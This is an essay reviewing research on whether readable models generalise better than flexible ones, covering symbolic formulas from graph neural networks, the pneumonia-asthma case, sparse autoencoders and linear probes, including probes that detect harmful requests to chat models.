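Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, compared very simple models with random forests and neural networks. They used nine datasets, with targets ranging from the melting points of compounds to the weights of fish. Each simple model was a straight line with one input, which a computer found by trial and error. It raised the original inputs to various powers or took their logarithms, multiplied two to five of the results together, and repeated this 500,000 times. It then kept the product that correlated best with the target in a separate validation set. For the strength of concrete, one such input was

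$$\frac{\text{cement}^{1/2}\times\text{age in days}^{1/4}}{\text{fine aggregate}^{1/2}\times\text{water}^{3/2}}.$$

The researchers tested interpolation by holding back cases at random, and extrapolation by sorting similar cases into clusters and assigning whole clusters to training, validation or testing. The table gives the median errors, scaled so that always guessing the average of the test cases would score 1.

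| Test | One-input linear models | Random forests and neural networks | Tests won by the linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 40% |

The linear models' error was twice the flexible learners' at interpolation but only about 5% larger at extrapolation. The flexible learners still did slightly better at extrapolation, with a lower median error and wins in 60% of the tests. The gap narrowed mainly because the flexible learners got much worse. Neither kind of model predicted unfamiliar clusters well, since the flexible learners' error of 0.77 corresponds to an R² of about 0.41 and the linear models' error of 0.81 to about 0.34.

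The results suggest that a good input mattered more than a small model. The linear models had two fitted coefficients on every dataset, but they almost always won at extrapolation on only two, fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, so low capacity doesn't explain where they won. On those two datasets, the search had found inputs that tracked the target very closely, with a typical r² above 0.85. Adding the discovered input to the flexible learners also improved their extrapolation, or left it unchanged, in most cases.

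The linear models also had more freedom than their number of coefficients suggests, because the computer chose each input from half a million candidates. It chose them using a cluster that the flexible learners had not trained on, which gave the linear models information about an extra region. The flexible learners ran with default settings, so tuning them might have changed the comparison in either direction.

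*Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) compares two methods that restrict a neural network to a small set of inputs. The networks classified images of digits whose colours matched the labels in training but became unreliable afterwards. The two methods were almost equally sparse (0.969 and 0.966 on the paper's measure), but the one trained to withstand deliberate disturbances to its inputs was more accurate after the change. Using few inputs is therefore not enough to keep a network accurate if those inputs include the misleading ones.

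### A formula extracted from a graph neural network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, turned a trained GNN into a formula. One part of the GNN computes a message from each neighbour, and another combines the sum of the messages with the node's own properties. During training, they penalised the messages so that the GNN would use as few numbers as possible in each one. A program then searched for short formulas that reproduced each part. They replaced the parts with these formulas and refitted the constants to the data.

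On simulated particles, this often recovered the true force law, such as a force that falls with the square of distance. *SymTorch* (2026) reports comparable results with a version that doesn't require knowing in advance how many dimensions the particles move in.

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. In a simulated universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, they predicted how much denser than average the matter around each halo was. The extracted formula was

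$$\text{excess density}_i=k_1+\frac{s_i}{k_2+k_3m_i},\qquad s_i=\sum_{j}\frac{m_j+k_4}{(k_5\,r_{ij})^{k_6}+k_7},$$

where m is a halo's mass, r is the distance between two halos, s adds up the influence of halo i's neighbours, and the ks are seven fitted constants. Heavy halos close by contribute most to the sum.

To test generalisation, they held out the 20% of halos in the densest regions and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The program found a formula of the same form.

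| Model | Average error on the training halos | Average error on the hidden dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training halos worse than the GNN, but its error on the dense halos was 37% smaller. The GNN had evidently learned a pattern that extended to dense regions, along with details that did not. The formula may have generalised better because it has only seven constants, or because its form is close to the true relationship. This result comes from one dataset divided in one way, and it can't separate those explanations. An older formula designed by hand has three constants and a larger error on the full data (0.121, compared with 0.088). Testing it on the dense halos would show whether having few constants is enough.

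Later work found a smaller difference. *A universal equation to predict $\Omega_{\rm m}$ from halo and galaxy catalogues* (Shao, de Santi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to the positions and speeds of halos to estimate how much of the universe's energy is matter. The GNN's average error was 6.4% and the formulas' was 6.7%. Both remained about as accurate on halos from simulation programs they had not been fitted to, although the formulas avoided some of the GNN's errors in borderline cases.

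Neither the formulas nor the GNN worked on galaxies as originally fitted. The formulas worked after the researchers re-tuned one parameter for each set of simulations, which is adaptation rather than transfer. That parameter only rescales the speeds before they enter the formulas, so the researchers could re-tune it for the GNN too.

Readability also helped Shao and colleagues repair the program's formulas. The original formulas used arbitrary combinations of two halos' speeds. The researchers rewrote them to use only the difference between the speeds, which respects a symmetry of the problem, and the formulas became more accurate. However, this repair also made the formulas' structure more correct.

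Formulas have an advantage when the true relationship is itself a short formula. In *UniSymNet* (2025), two programs that search for formulas beat a standard neural network on ranges twice as long as the training range, but the benchmark problems were short formulas. On messier problems, a formula may have to become unreadable to stay accurate. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (Yao, Reuter and Xu, 2026) extracted formulas from GNNs for three problems in chemistry and materials science, and the GNNs generally had the lowest errors. For the energy with which molecules bind to metal surfaces, the most accurate extracted model had 1,912 coefficients and terms and an error of 0.23 electronvolts, while a version with 801 had an error of 0.27. Few people could follow either model from inputs to prediction, so Yao and colleagues compress such models further before trying to interpret them.

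### A model that scored asthma as protective

The best-known case of human repair comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

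The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to treat at home would remove the intensive care that made the prediction true. Suppose 20% of these patients would die with ordinary care and 8% with intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die. A model that predicts 8% for patients with asthma is accurate on past records but dangerously wrong for a patient who is sent home because of that prediction. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it might have learned this pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

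Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model of the form

$$\text{log-odds of death}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k).$$

Each f is a learned curve or surface that a doctor can inspect as a graph. The model was about as accurate as a random forest, and it also scored asthma as protective. A modeller can see this and remove or redraw that part of the model. Deleting asthma from the data before training may not work, because the model can learn the same effect from inputs correlated with asthma, such as the drugs a patient takes.

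The model was just as readable before anyone removed the effect of asthma, yet that version would have failed under a new treatment policy. The usual test score wouldn't show the benefit of this repair and can even get worse, because asthma does predict survival among held-back patients from the same hospitals. Measuring the benefit would require data from a hospital where patients with asthma receive ordinary care.

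Rudin's 2018 paper argues for readable models in high-stakes decisions, and repair is central to the argument. Rudin argues that when the inputs are meaningful, readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes. Many models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be readable. Building a model takes several rounds, and people who can see how it uses the data can correct the data and try again, which may make the final model more accurate. Rudin gives the example of a neural network for chest X-rays that relied partly on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine and not the disease.

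But readable models can rest on coincidences too. If many models fit equally well, some of the readable ones will be wrong, as Leinweber's butter and sheep showed. People also tend to notice only the faults that surprise them. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous to someone with pneumonia. People would probably have missed a coincidence that matched their expectations. This objection doesn't refute Rudin's argument, which requires only that people catch some faults. But the argument supports inspecting and correcting models, and doesn't imply that a readable model will transfer better if nobody corrects it.

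### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can train classifiers on readable and unreadable descriptions of the same text. As a language model processes text, it computes numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. It is usually a logistic regression with one learned weight for each activation. Probes take little compute to run, but people usually can't interpret the individual weights.

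A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) re-expresses the activations in terms of features that are meant to be readable. It learns a large set of directions d and approximates the list of activations, a, as

$$a\approx b+\sum_k z_k d_k,$$

with nearly all of the feature values z equal to zero for any piece of text. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. People, or another language model, then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, for instance "mentions of living rooms". A probe can use a handful of these features instead of the raw activations, which makes it smaller and easier to read.

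Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, expected readable features to help in difficult conditions. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and tested probes in four ways:

- **Scarce data.** The training set had between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- **Class imbalance.** Between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive.
- **Label noise.** The researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
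- **Covariate shift.** On eight tasks, they changed the test prompts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

For scarce data and class imbalance, they picked the method with the best validation score, as someone choosing among methods would. They did this first with five standard methods and then with SAE probes added, and compared the results on new data. Adding SAE probes did not improve the results on average. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are noisy or the prompts change (covariate shift), so in those cases they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with noisy labels and often did worse under covariate shift.

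In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. When the researchers tested the feature on translations of the phrase, it didn't respond to the French one at all. Its label was easy to read but described what the feature did in English, so a readable feature can still fail to match its label in a new setting.

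Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the SAE probes had relied on coincidences. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then kept only the most relevant one. This raised the AUC on two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost under the shift. They concluded that the probes had failed mainly because the relevant features did not generalise, rather than because of irrelevant ones.

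### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model. The test requests came from other datasets and used unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in a harmful sentence.

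An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these requests. Probes that used one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it nearly perfectly but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstructed activations lost only 0.002 of AUC on familiar requests but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A feature set that looks almost complete on familiar data can therefore still lack information needed for unfamiliar data.

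Smith and colleagues expected a short list of readable features to exclude coincidental patterns. They later doubted that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. A good SAE may also represent misleading patterns as clearly as meaningful ones.

The readable features did help the researchers find a fault in the data. One of the best features for separating harmless from harmful requests seemed to detect question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless examples included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training both kinds of probe, so the SAE helped improve the linear probe's training data too. They expect that the linear probe would otherwise have learned the same shortcut and transferred less well.

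Such repairs may not require SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find a similar shortcut in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. But they could also find it by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at the words that activated it most. Both teams' results support looking inside a model so that people can fix such shortcuts, but they don't show how much better the probes transfer afterwards.

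Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, objects that recent tests mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift, and so may underestimate SAEs. The objection applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested noisy labels and covariate shift. But their noise was random, whereas human labelling mistakes often follow a pattern, and only eight of their tasks involved a shift.

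### What the tests of 2026 add

Current SAEs could be poor implementations of a good idea. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this with artificial activations made from known concepts. The concepts outnumbered the activations, but only a few concepts were active at once. The test cases combined concepts that never occurred together in training. For example, if the concept of interest always appears with a second concept in training, a classifier can rely on the second one and then fail when the two appear separately.

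A method given the true direction of each concept was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. An older method that learned the directions from data reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but did worse than the probe with many more. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the raw activations, and many of the directions the SAEs had learned were badly wrong. Keeping those directions but calculating the features more carefully hardly improved the results.

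All of these methods except the linear probe describe activations as a short list of active features. Their results differed because some had the right directions and others did not, which is strong evidence that correct structure matters more than a readable format. However, the artificial data was built from sparse concepts, and real language models may not work this way. On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. Those scores are for ordinary held-out text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

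Better training narrows the gap without closing it. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changed how SAEs learn and substantially improved their average AUC on eight tasks with a distribution shift, but probes on the raw activations still did better. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data without a shift, linear probes detected known features with an F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases detected.)

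SAEs may be more useful for warning of problems than as inputs to a classifier. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses SAE directions to recognise unfamiliar inputs and to locate where a model relies on misleading features. These warnings could help people find where the model needs repair.

Linear probes are not reliably robust either, so Smith and colleagues' score of 0.999 is not typical of every task. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how probes trained to recognise true statements failed on negated ones, perhaps because they had learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes performed poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.

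*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probes did worse on unfamiliar kinds of task, although new probes trained on those tasks could still do well. The activations still contained the information, but their relation to correctness had changed, which is a mechanism shift for the original probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) warns that a score can also fall because the new data contain less information about what the probe predicts.

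Some probes do still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a language model had mixed up which facts in a text belonged together. Without retraining, the probe detected these mix-ups better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested, under each of three shifts, such as unfamiliar names. With two shifts at once, it was better on five of the six.

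In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) separates low capacity from readability. Alpman trained probes on one language model and moved them to another, using unlabelled text to match the two models' activations. The probes that transferred best used only the difference between the two classes' average activations, and they matched or beat tuned logistic regression on four core tasks. Such a probe has as many weights as logistic regression and is no easier to read, but the class averages fix its direction, so it has less freedom to fit peculiarities of the training data.
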